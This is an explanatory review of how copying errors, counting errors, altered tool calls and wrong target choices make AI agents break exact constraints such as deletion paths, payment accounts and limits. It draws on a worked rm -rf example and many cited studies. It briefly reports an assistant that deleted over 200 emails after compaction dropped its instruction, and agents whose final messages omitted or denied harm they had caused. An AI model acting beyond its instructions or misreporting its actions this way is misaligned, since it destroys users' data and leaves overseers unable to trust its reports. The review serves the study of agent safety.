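# Copying and counting errors as a cause of unsafe actions by AI agents

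## Exact constraints and the points at which an agent can break them

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions on a computer. The model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model picks the next one based on the result. Some agents run commands for programmers, while others send and delete mail, fill in web forms or sign payments.

Much of an agent's work comes with exact constraints. A coding agent might be allowed to delete files only under one path, and a payment agent to pay only one account, up to a set amount. Such a constraint depends on an exact value, which is an argument that must match character for character or digit for digit, such as a path, an account number or a maximum count. A wrong character that would be a minor error in a meeting summary can turn a permitted deletion into a harmful one if it occurs in a path.

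It is hard to establish how often agents break exact constraints, and why, because several pieces of software lie between the user's request and its effect on the disk. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete exactly three folders under `/data/atlas`: `run-1047`, `run-1074` and `old exports`. The same project also contains `run-1407`, which holds the only copy of some results, and a folder called `old`. The agent must not delete either of these.

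### From the instruction to the deleted folders

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually several characters long, rather than in individual letters. Software first converts the instruction into these tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that the model receives each token as a number standing for an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives the three folder names along with the rest of the conversation, which includes standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. All of this has to fit into the context window, which is limited in size, and a single request can lead to hundreds of actions. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction.

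Shortening the conversation can introduce an error before the model has written anything. If the shortened version keeps "delete the old run folders in atlas" but loses the three names, the model works without the constraint. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case, in which a user had told an OpenClaw personal assistant only to suggest deletions. Compaction removed the instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

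Next, the model has to work out what the words refer to. Suppose a test machine and a live server both have a folder `/data/atlas`, and the agent has access to both. The user meant the test machine, but the agent picks the live server, which loses three folders even though every character of the path is right. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) defines this kind of failure as a correct tool applied to an incorrect entity. In its standard example, an agent asked to email Alex about the launch correctly chooses the email tool but writes to the wrong Alex. If the instruction and the surroundings leave more than one candidate, the paper treats asking the user as the safe response and any action as unsafe, because the agent has guessed.

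With the target settled, the model writes a tool call: a message that asks software to run an action with stated arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, stresses how plain the mechanism is. A tool call is text in an agreed format, and the model produces it token by token like any other text. The correct call in this case carries the command

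`rm -rf /data/atlas/run-1047 /data/atlas/run-1074 "/data/atlas/old exports"`

where `rm` is the program that deletes files, and the letters `rf` make it delete whole folders, without asking and without complaining about names that do not exist. At this step the model can make a copying error: it has `run-1047` in view and writes `run-1407`. It can also make a counting error, which means getting a number of items, a position, a digit or a unit wrong. The user said three folders and the command lists four.

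The call then goes to the harness, the program that runs the model as an agent, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four core elements of a harness (a loop of reasoning and action, tools, context management, and runtime safeguards) and finds all four in Anthropic's Claude Code and in Codex. A harness typically checks the form of a call before running it, but this check doesn't catch `run-1407` written in place of `run-1047`, because both are well formed.

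For a command like this one, the harness passes the text to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. GNU's *What is a shell?*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, describes a shell as a macro processor, meaning that it expands text into larger expressions. According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, Bash reads the command, splits it into words based on the quotation marks, groups the words into commands, expands abbreviations such as wildcards, sets up any redirection of input and output, and then executes the command. Afterwards, it can collect an exit status, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed.

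The quotation marks around `/data/atlas/old exports` keep the space from splitting the name. If some layer of the harness strips them, the shell reads two names, `/data/atlas/old` and `exports`. `rm` then deletes the folder `old`, which exists, and skips `exports`, which doesn't, without an error. This is a changed call, a tool call that software altered after the model wrote it, so that a different action ran. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count five hand-overs between a model's command and the program that executes it, any of which can alter the text unnoticed.

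This route may include a guard. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists the usual forms: permission checks, policy rules, validation of arguments, and approval by a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in Claude Code can deny an action, ask the user about it or allow it. The harness checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. A guard fails when its rule is looser than the user's constraint. For example, a rule that permits deletion anywhere under `/data/atlas` also permits the deletion of `run-1407`. To stop it, an allowlist, a list of the only permitted targets, would have to contain the three exact paths. A person asked to approve the deletion may also miss the error, because 1407 looks a lot like 1047. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users who must repeatedly approve actions stop paying close attention.

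Where a safeguard is applied also affects which errors it can catch. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code applies its permission rules before a tool runs. The operating system enforces the separate sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) while the command is running. A permission rule can therefore approve a correctly quoted command that later loses its quotation marks. The rules also apply only to tool calls, not to the processes those calls start, according to course slides from UT Austin. If the agent puts the three deletions into a script and runs it, the rule applies to the command that starts the script, not to the deletions inside it.

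Finally, the program acts on whatever the path refers to at that moment. If a nightly job has renamed the folders since the agent last listed them, `run-1047` may now hold this week's results, and the command will delete them even if the agent copied the path correctly. Because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, the harness returns an empty result with an exit status of zero, and the agent tells the user that the three folders are gone.

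### Why the causes look alike in a log

An agent has a wrong target when it acts on the wrong environment, path or recipient, or uses the wrong amount, whatever the cause. Several of the errors described above lead to this.

| Error | What the model wrote | What `rm` received | What disappeared in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error | `run-1407` in place of `run-1047` | the same | `run-1407` |
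| Counting error | the three right folders and a fourth | the same | the fourth folder |
| Changed call | `"/data/atlas/old exports"` | `/data/atlas/old` and `exports` | `old` |
| Wrong choice of target | the three right paths, on the live server | the same | three folders on the live server |

A log usually contains what the model wrote and what came back. In the Codex sample that Bolin prints, an action consists of a call, with the tool's name, the command and the working folder, followed by its output. Yang and colleagues point out that such a record does not include what each piece of software along the way received. The log therefore shows a correct command for the changed call, and someone who later finds `old` missing has little reason to suspect the quotation marks.

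Another reason a copying error is hard to tell from a wrong choice is that the log shows `run-1407` but may not show which folder the model meant. The model may have meant `run-1047` and miscopied it, or it may have wrongly concluded that `run-1407` was the obsolete folder and written that name correctly. Any reasoning the model wrote beforehand can help to decide between these explanations. The agent's account afterwards is poor evidence. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents, ran current models on them, and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

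Each row in the table is a silent error, a wrong action that returns no error message to the agent. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 56 small Bash tasks and inspected the resulting files instead of trusting the exit status. Depending on the configuration, 23.4% to 47.0% of the failed runs had reported success.

Even when an error message appears, it may not show whether the model or the software spoiled the command, because it refers to the agent's text in either case. Yang and colleagues tested how well a language model could identify the cause from the record alone, using 102 commands that had failed with an error. Human annotators traced 56 of the failures to the software between the model and the program. One version of the automated judge, which read the whole record at once, attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model and none to that software. Two other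 versions caught some of the 56, but wrongly attributed failures to the software so often that their agreement with the annotators was close to chance. Public incident reports give even less detail than logs, since they tend to describe the outcome and seldom the mechanism.

So three explanations compete for the same missing folder:

- The model miscopies or miscounts. It has the right value in view and writes a slightly different one, so the remedy would be a more accurate model or a limit on what the model can write.
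- Software changes a correct command on its way to the program. A more accurate model would not help, because its output was right already.
- The agent chooses the wrong folder, server or recipient and spells it correctly. Better copying would only carry out the mistake more faithfully.

### Counting the expected harm

An error rate alone does not tell anyone how much damage to expect. Most calls may be harmless, a wrong path may lead nowhere, and a guard may catch the rest. Four factors put these together:

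**expected harmful actions = number of calls × error rate per call × share of errors that name something real × share not stopped**

Only calls that carry an exact value matter here. Their number can grow quickly. Yang and colleagues collected 47,828 shell commands from 261 working sessions of six developers at one company over 11 weeks, or about 180 per session.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. A small team's agents make 50,000 calls that each contain an exact value. One call in 1,000 has a wrong value, which gives 50 errors. One in ten of those wrong values names something that exists, which leaves 5. The guard fails to stop two in five of those, which leaves 2 expected harmful actions. If the errors occur independently, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 86%. The factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the expected number of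 harmful actions.

The last factor has to be the share of errors not stopped among those that name something real, not among all errors. In the invented case, a guard that only rejects nonexistent paths stops 45 of the 50 errors, which looks like a 90% success rate. But it lets through all 5 dangerous errors, the only ones that would have done damage without the guard.

The factors also differ between the explanations, so each one needs its own calculation. A random slip in a path often produces a path that doesn't exist, while an agent that picks the wrong folder from a list has picked a real one. With the numbers above and the same guard, wrong choices in one of every 10,000 calls would do as much harm as slips in one of every 1,000.

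## The first explanation: models copy characters unreliably

Some engineers hold that a language model should never have to type a raw identifier, because they think a program that predicts text token by token is the wrong tool for exact values. Tian Pan's *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* (2026) argues this most forcefully. It opens with a story about a support agent that looks up a customer, summarises the account and issues a refund. The customer's record is `acct_7H9j3`, but the model writes `acct_7H9j2`, which belongs to someone else. The refund goes to the wrong customer, even though every step reports success.

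The story and the other cases in the post are illustrations, and Pan doesn't tie any of them to a company or a date. Pan argues that identifiers differ from ordinary text because grammar and meaning narrow down the next word in a sentence, while the earlier characters in a random string give no clue to the next one. The model can only get that character from the original. Pan adds that a corrupted identifier often still has a valid format, and that teams miss the problem in testing because the identifiers in their test data look nothing alike. Pan concludes that the harness should keep the real identifiers and give the model short labels for them.

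Other practitioners describe the same trouble with UUIDs, a standard type of identifier with 32 mostly random hexadecimal digits and four hyphens. Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) reports that models sometimes swapped two characters, mixed up two UUIDs or invented one, and did so more often when the prompt contained more UUIDs. Bhayani's *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* (2026) attributes invented UUIDs to models imitating what a UUID looks like instead of recalling a value. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers counted from zero, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks. Anthropic's report carries the most weight of the three because a company has little reason to advertise a weakness in its own model. None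 of the three gives an error rate.

### How an identifier splits into tokens

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are pieces of text that occur often. A common word is usually a single token, while a random string is built from whatever tokens fit. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale ran text through OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and counted 24 tokens for one UUID and one for a three-digit number.

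Tokens vary in length and don't follow the groups a person sees. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One OpenAI tokenizer turns a run of 300 b's into 75 tokens of four b's each. A run of 302 becomes the same 75 tokens followed by one token of two b's. The model receives only these tokens, not the total of 302.

The folder names from the deletion example split unevenly too. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits `1047` into `104` and `7`, and `1407` into `140` and `7`. A person who types `1407` instead of `1047` has swapped two neighbouring digits, whereas a model that makes this error has chosen one wrong token from the thousand possible three-digit tokens and then continued correctly.

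### Copying by matching what came before

A model draws on earlier text through attention, an operation that computes a weighted combination of information from earlier tokens. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways attention could copy a string. A model could copy by position, looking up the twentieth token of the original to write the twentieth token of the copy. Or it could copy by context, finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear earlier in the text and writing whatever came next there. Researchers use the term "induction heads" for the parts of a model that copy by context.

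Copying by position always gives the right answer, but it is hard to learn. The distance back to the right token depends on the length of the string, so a rule that works for a 20-token string fails for a 300-token one. Copying by context works at any distance, as long as the last few tokens occur in only one place.

Wen and colleagues proved that a model with a single attention layer and a standard way of encoding position can't correctly copy every string of up to five binary symbols. Two layers are enough, and large models have many more, so the team attributes large models' failures to what the models learn in training. In a small model that the team trained, some of the attention went to the markers around the string, which helps with copying by position, and some followed the context. On one string that this model miscopied, its final layer gave weight to both the right token and wrong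 ones nearby. Commercial models may have the same mixture of attention, which would explain the errors described below, but this is a conjecture.

A case from OpenAI's developer forum can be followed token by token. In the thread *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, a user reported that the model had to repeat

`8dbe6430-8164-473a-abf5-333181908ab1`

and wrote

`8dbe6430-8164-473a-abf5-333181908abf5`

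The user noticed that the new ending looked like part of another group, and `abf5` is the fourth group. Nobody examined the model's internals while it did this, so the following account is a reconstruction. Suppose the tokenizer splits the last two groups into `ab`, `f`, `5`, `-`, `333`, `181`, `908`, `ab` and `1`. The real boundaries may differ.

1. The model has just written the hyphen before the last group. There are four hyphens in the UUID, but only one of them follows `f` and `5`, and the token after it is `333`. The model writes `333`.
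2. Each of the next tokens has only one possible successor. `333` leads to `181`, `181` to `908`, and `908` to `ab`.
3. The last token is now `ab`, which occurs twice in the original. The first `ab` is followed by `f` and the second by `1`. Looking back one token further, to `908`, would settle the matter. If the match on `ab` alone gets too much weight, the model writes `f`.
4. The sequence `ab`, `f` occurs only once, and `5` comes next. The model writes `5`.
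5. In the original, a hyphen follows the `5`. The model stops instead, perhaps because it has some information about its position and this is the last group.

Only the third step is wrong. After that, the model copies accurately but from the wrong place, so a single slip can produce several wrong characters that all look plausible. Here they made the UUID one character too long, so a length check would have caught the error.

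Two identifiers with a shared prefix are more dangerous. If `acct_7H9j2` and `acct_7H9j3` are both in view, everything the model has written before the last character matches both, so it has to choose that character using information from elsewhere, such as which customer opened the ticket. If it gets the character wrong, it writes a valid account number, the same one it would have written if it had confused the two customers.

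### Strong models copy short strings almost perfectly

Several recent models copy random strings very well, although Pan writes that a language model has never been trained to do so faithfully. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to repeat strings of random lowercase letters, with 50 strings at each of five lengths from 30 to 3,000 characters. They counted a copy as correct only if every character matched, and they describe the models' accuracy as near-perfect.

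The strings were long enough for fifty trials to reveal a rare error. A model that copied all fifty of the 3,000-character strings correctly would have reproduced 150,000 characters, about as many as there are in 4,200 UUIDs. If errors were equally likely at every character, this would put the model's error rate below roughly one in 1,400 UUIDs, with 95% confidence. The earlier calculation assumed one wrong value per 1,000 calls, which would be too high for such a model, at least when there is only one string to copy.

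Further evidence comes from coding agents, many of which edit files with a tool that requires an exact copy of the text being replaced, so every edit also tests copying. Ronacher looked into calls by recent Claude models that the edit tool of Pi, a coding harness, had rejected. In the calls he inspected, the model had copied the old text correctly, byte for byte, and the tool had rejected the call because the model had added fields that don't exist. He doesn't say how many calls he inspected, and program code is more predictable than an account number.

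So the claim that models can't copy identifiers is out of date for strong models and short, isolated strings. The three folder names in the deletion example are among the easiest strings to copy. But an agent's working conditions often differ from a prompt with one random string in several ways that make copying harder.

### Repetition

Guo and colleagues gave the same models strings with long runs of one letter, and accuracy fell. Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. In other trials it stopped too early, and it returned nothing 112 times, though never on random strings. When every token is the same, the preceding text matches every point in the run, so the model can use only position to track its place.

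The team also proved that certain simplified models must fail at this. These models add up contributions from the tokens with limited numerical precision, and once there are enough identical tokens, adding another no longer changes the rounded sum. The next prediction then stays the same however long the string gets, so a model that keeps copying long enough to reach the end can't stop there. The proof doesn't cover the method that most leading models use to encode position, but a small model with that method had similar trouble in the team's experiments. At lengths close to the longest it had trained on, it copied 97% of random strings correctly but only 26% of strings made of a single letter, and the 26% figure varied widely between training runs.

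Milder repetition also causes errors. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 tokens long. They also asked the models to convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. The measurements came from simulated experiments, such as oscillations, and the same values often recurred. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often dropped well below 50% on the longer ones. Because longer inputs are harder in any case, the team ran another test with the length fixed at 1,000. They repeated a block of four to ten symbols and then flipped some of the symbols at random. The models made more copying errors when more of the repetition remained intact.

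An agent rarely has to copy 300 b's, but it often reads repetitive text. A directory listing may show `/data/atlas/run-` before every number, and a long session repeats the same paths in commands, results and error messages. Neither team tested text of this kind, so it's unclear how well these error rates apply to it.

### Long lists and many identifiers

Some tasks require an agent to copy a whole list, such as an allowlist or a table of account numbers. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to write Python code containing 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers with 28 digits each. Every model had 200 attempts at each length. A number counted as correct only if it appeared in the code digit for digit. The table shows five of the models.

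| Model | Runs with all 100 numbers correct | Numbers correct, list of 100 | List of 300 | List of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 73.9% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 99.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 99.7% | 23.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 99.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0% | 44.0% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

No model produced a single complete list of 300 or 500 numbers.

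A model's average accuracy does not determine how often it copies a whole list correctly. Both Llama models copied 99.7% of the numbers in the short lists, but the larger one left at least one number missing or wrong in a third of its runs, and the smaller one in only about one run in 18. If a model copies each item correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets a list of *N* items entirely right with probability *q*^*N*. For 100 items and the larger model's accuracy, this gives about 72%, not far from the 66.5% measured. The smaller model did much better than the formula predicts because its errors were concentrated in a few runs.

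With longer lists, the models mostly left numbers out rather than miscopying them. The output contained none of the expected numbers in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500. The best runs with 500 numbers got a little over halfway through the list, which Haque and colleagues think may reflect a limit on output length. These results are therefore more relevant to an allowlist that loses entries than to a path with a wrong character. The models are also older and weaker than those Guo and colleagues tested.

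*A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found a similar decline when models had to write a list in reverse order. It attributes the decline to small amounts of noise in attention that add up over many steps. The strongest of the three models tested did markedly better than the other two.

There is much less evidence on how many identifiers a prompt can contain before a model starts to confuse them. Dexter reports that confusion increases with the number of identifiers but gives no figures. In Hale's test, Claude Haiku made many more errors with UUIDs than with plain integers when it handled 100 of them, but there was no clear difference with 50. None of these tests varied how similar the identifiers were while keeping their length and number the same. Pan's argument depends on that comparison, because the wrong refund requires two almost identical account numbers.

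### Unusual characters

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), a study of how agents react to failed tool calls, produced the clearest case of misspelled file paths by accident. It named its working folders after the software being tested, and one program's name contained Korean characters, which the models had to copy into file paths. With the program's error-recovery feature on, Qwen3-8B misspelled the path in 10 of 18 runs. The larger Qwen3-32B's tool calls instead broke off at the first Korean character, in 12 of 18 runs with the feature on and 3 of 18 with it off. When the study repeated the experiment with folder names in plain Latin characters, only one call broke off in 72 runs.

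At the point where Qwen3-32B failed, it gave the correct character a probability of 7% and a control marker that opens a new conversation turn 28%. In llama.cpp, another program for running models, the figures were 14% and 21%. llama.cpp blocks tokens that would break the format of a tool call, so the call stayed well-formed, but the character was missing from the path. The uncertainty came from the model, and the software determined whether it led to a visibly broken call or a well-formed one with the wrong path.

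The 18 runs covered only six tasks, and both models are small by current standards, so the results don't establish a general error rate for Korean, let alone for other scripts. But they show that a model can handle ordinary paths and still fail on a rare character, which a test with English folder names wouldn't reveal.

### Values that a model reads from images or speech

An agent sometimes has to read a value from an image. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) gave 3,000 photos and scans of Swedish receipts to GPT-4o and to ARIA, an open model. They checked the models' output for five fields, including the date, the total and the seller's organisation number, against the known answers, and sorted the mistakes by hand into three categories. In an identification mistake, the model failed to find the right information and returned something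 else or nothing. In a presentation mistake, it found the right information but got a few characters wrong. In the third category, skewed training data, it returned a value that wasn't on the receipt and that the researchers traced to its training.

| Category | GPT-4o, all fields | GPT-4o, organisation numbers | ARIA, all fields | ARIA, organisation numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 138 | 24 | 4,124 | 1,847 |
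| Presentation | 403 | 233 | 605 | 39 |
| Skewed training data | 103 | 94 | 129 | 5 |
| Total | 644 | 351 | 4,858 | 1,891 |

ARIA made over seven times as many mistakes as GPT-4o, but most were easy to notice. Of its 1,891 mistakes on organisation numbers, 98% were empty fields. GPT-4o usually gave an answer, and nearly two thirds of its mistakes were near misses. It got a few characters of the organisation number wrong on 233 of the 3,000 receipts, or about 8%, compared with 13 for the total amount. GPT-4o scored much better, but its mistakes are harder to catch when an agent acts on these values.

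The 8% includes reading errors as well as copying errors, because the presentation category counts misread characters, such as a 3 in place of an 8. Many of the receipts were creased, which makes characters harder to read. An agent that receives a path as text doesn't have this difficulty.

Pelgrom and Grahn also tried to sort mistakes automatically, using a similarity score that divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two strings. All presentation mistakes scored at least 60%, and all identification mistakes scored less. As they acknowledge, this is partly true by definition, since a near miss has to resemble the right answer. The method also wouldn't work for the folders in the deletion example. `run-1407` scores 88% against `run-1047`, but so does `run-1074`, which the user also named. An agent that picked the wrong sibling folder and spelled it correctly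 would appear to have made a copying error.

In *Incorrect values passed to tools*, a support thread about voice agents, a user reported that the transcript contained the correct bank sort code, 000400, but the tool received 400000. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, the wrong code is the same two tokens in reverse order, which would fit a copying error. But the cause is unknown, because nobody in the thread checked whether the model or the software around it had changed the number. The only reply recommended clearer instructions and a validation step.

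## Why models miscount, and what that does to limits and amounts

A counting error puts the wrong quantity into a command, or makes an agent act too many or too few times. Many of the constraints on agents are numbers:

| Constraint | Example | Possible result of a counting error |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | delete at most 50 files | a 51st file disappears |
| Exact number | retry a failed payment exactly twice | the agent tries a third time |
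| Line range | remove lines 40 to 52 | line 53 goes too |
| Batch size | email 100 customers at a time | 110 get the message |
| Decimal places | give 2.75065 to three places | 2.750 instead of 2.751 |
| Unit | pay 1,250 cents | the agent pays 1,250 dollars |

Often the model only has to copy the number. If the instruction allows 50 deletions and a tool takes the maximum as an argument, the model writes `50`, and strong models copy short strings almost perfectly. The task is harder when the number isn't in the text and the model has to work out how many files a list contains, how many it has already deleted, or which line is the fortieth.

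### Counting without a counter

A program counts by keeping a variable in memory and adding one to it for each item. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has no such variable. It draws on earlier tokens through attention, which produces weighted averages, and an average alone does not give the total.

Suppose part of a model spreads its attention evenly over the items in a list and one marker at the start. The model can then estimate the number of items from the marker's share of the attention. With 5 items the marker gets 1/6, and with 6 items it gets 1/7, a drop of about 0.024. Between 50 and 51 items the drop is only about 0.0004, so a small amount of noise that leaves 5 and 6 distinct will make 50 and 51 hard to tell apart.

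*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, found something similar in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To tell whether the next word fits, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, but it receives only tokens. Some of its attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, estimate how many tokens have followed the previous line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct the result if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head covers a different range, and the sum of their outputs is more accurate than any single head's output.

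The sum is still an estimate. The team found ten internal signals for the character count, each active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. The ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a quantity from a network's internal state, and its typical error was about five characters. That is accurate enough for line breaks, which Haiku usually predicted correctly by the third line of a text, but not for enforcing an exact limit.

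The researchers also disrupted the count by inserting the characters `@@` into ordinary text. In records of code changes, these characters mark a place where a fresh count might start. The inserted characters drew some heads' attention away from the line break, and the model stopped predicting a new line where one was due. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few that had a large effect mostly came from code, which coding agents read regularly.

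Theory also suggests that this way of counting has a limit. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Yehudai and colleagues that a transformer can count how often a token occurs in a text if the size of its internal representation grows in proportion to the text's length. Both the theory and experiments suggest that it fails below that size. A finished model has a fixed size, so it should fail on a long enough text unless it counts in some other way.

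### A correct count can still lead to a wrong answer

The blurring shows up in tests. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which 12 groups of open models had to count between 1 and 20 short records hidden in long passages. When the models had to answer immediately, their median accuracy in passages of 1,000 tokens was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. In the two models the team examined most closely, the internal states for neighbouring counts lay closer together as the count grew.

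Blurring can't explain every error. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on lists of 3 to 15 items. On common English words, accuracy ranged from about 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 89% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The smaller Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten words correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. It did much better on even lengths than on odd ones, which is hard to explain by blurring alone.

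The probes in this study recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. When the team supplied the first digit of the answer, 1, for lists of eleven items, Qwen 2.5 32B gave an 11% probability to a second 1 and an 89% probability to a 2. The model seems to have had the right count internally but lost it before producing the output, though a probe's success doesn't prove that the model itself could use the information.

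For a limit, the direction of a counting error matters as much as its frequency, because an agent that undercounts its deletions goes over the limit, while one that overcounts them stops too early. In five of the seven models, at least three quarters of the wrong answers on common words were too low, and for Llama 3.1 70B the share was 99%.

Ait Hou and colleagues also reworded the question as a constraint on a tool call, asking for the number of arguments the model would pass. Both models tested this way, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B, still did worse on odd lengths and still answered with nearby even numbers. The models only wrote a number and no tool ran, but the quiz format alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

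### Short lists are now easy and long ones are not

In the best-known counting failure, older chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry", largely because models receive tokens instead of letters. This has little bearing on a deletion limit, where the items to count are usually separate names.

Newer models count short lists well. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed each model three solved examples, then asked for the length of lists with up to 20 items. Qwen3.5 scored 78% in its 2-billion-parameter version, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion, and the larger models stayed at that level. None of them wrote out intermediate steps. Much of the gap between these scores and the 0% for twenty records in Shan and colleagues' test probably arises because those records were scattered through unrelated prose, while a plain list contains only the items.

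Ríos-García and colleagues tested how well o3, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 count the items in a list. The lists had 7 to 17, 85 to 115 or 550 to 650 items, with no duplicates and a clear separator. The models were less accurate on longer lists. Accuracy also depended on the kind of item. Across six categories, which included cities, chemicals and phone numbers, the gap between the easiest and the hardest was 41 percentage points for o3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Most of the models tagged every item more reliably than they counted the items, so they recognised the items but got the total wrong. More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, so an agent that reports having processed exactly 600 records may be guessing.

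All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Writing the items out, or running code

A model can avoid much of the difficulty by listing the items one at a time. When Shan and colleagues let the models reason in writing before they answered, average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. At each step, the model's attention went mainly to the next record instead of spreading over all of them. Writing the list also helped the model keep track of its progress. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier could identify the running count from the model's internal state 98% of the time while the model wrote the list, compared with 46% when it read the passage without listing. In Ait Hou and colleagues' test, listing the items first also raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B to between 98% and 100% for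 both odd and even lengths.

The model can still skip a record or include one twice when it writes the list, and the risk of an error grows with the number of items, as it does when a model copies a long list. If each item has an independent 1 in 100 chance of error, the model counts 50 items correctly about 61% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it does so about 95% of the time. Longer texts make each step harder. With five records to find and reasoning switched on, Ministral 3 8B was right 97% of the time in passages of 1,000 tokens and 70% in passages of 20,000.

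More reasoning doesn't guarantee a better count. Ríos-García and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort and saw no notable change in accuracy. A Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still made the odd-number errors in Ait Hou and colleagues' test. The benefit of reasoning seems to come from listing the items, which a model may not do without being told to.

When Ríos-García and colleagues gave three of their models a Python tool and asked them to submit each list together with its length, accuracy rose, but it varied even more with the kind of item than before. The study doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the lists were in the prompt, so the model had to type the items into its program. If it leaves one out, as models often did when Haque and colleagues had them copy long lists of numbers, the program correctly counts an incomplete list. A program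 that reads the names directly from the disk avoids this problem.

### Reading line numbers by eye

Agents don't always use the tools they have. Roig (2025) reviewed 900 runs by hand in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, 30 for each combination of model and task. In two tasks, the agent had to extract lines from a text file by line number. Its file-reading tool could return a single line, or a range with the line numbers shown. In another task, the agent had to find the number of customers in a table and their average age, which it could compute with Python. The models ran without a reasoning mode.

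| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines from a file | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Seven lines from a longer file | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Customers and average age | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Granite's six failures on the seven-line task are the most telling. Each time, it requested one large block, such as lines 7 to 104, without line numbers, and picked out the seven lines itself. It got only the first line right in four of these runs and all seven wrong in the other two. The last requested line was wrong every time, although it was the last line of the block. Granite succeeded in all 24 runs where it requested one line at a time. DeepSeek V3.1 also read a large block in four runs, but with line numbers switched on, and made no mistakes.

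Not every failure in the table is a counting error. On the two-line task, Granite's six failures came from malformed tool calls, and DeepSeek's three came from dropping the full stop at the end of each line. Llama's only failure on that task was an off-by-one error, in which it requested the right range but then took the second line of the block instead of the first. On the customer task, Granite never used Python and instead tried to read the answers directly from the customer table.

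Models find it even harder to count positions from the end of a list. In Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 9B found the right item in a 20-item list 84% of the time when counting from the start, but only 16% of the time when counting from the end. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning off, misidentified the second-to-last letter in a list of four letters in 27% of trials. Reasoning raised Qwen3.6 35B's average accuracy on position questions like these from 63% to 94%. An instruction to remove "the last three entries" is therefore riskier than one that gives line numbers, unless the agent uses a program to find the entries.

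### Decimal places and units

A model can get an amount wrong even when it has read the exact figure. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The wrong options typically differed from the right one only in the last digit. In one case, the simulator's report gave an acidity of 2.751. The agent, running GPT-5.1, had also asked for a second file, which gave the same result as 2.75065. It read only that file, cut the number to 2.750 instead of rounding it, and chose the wrong option.

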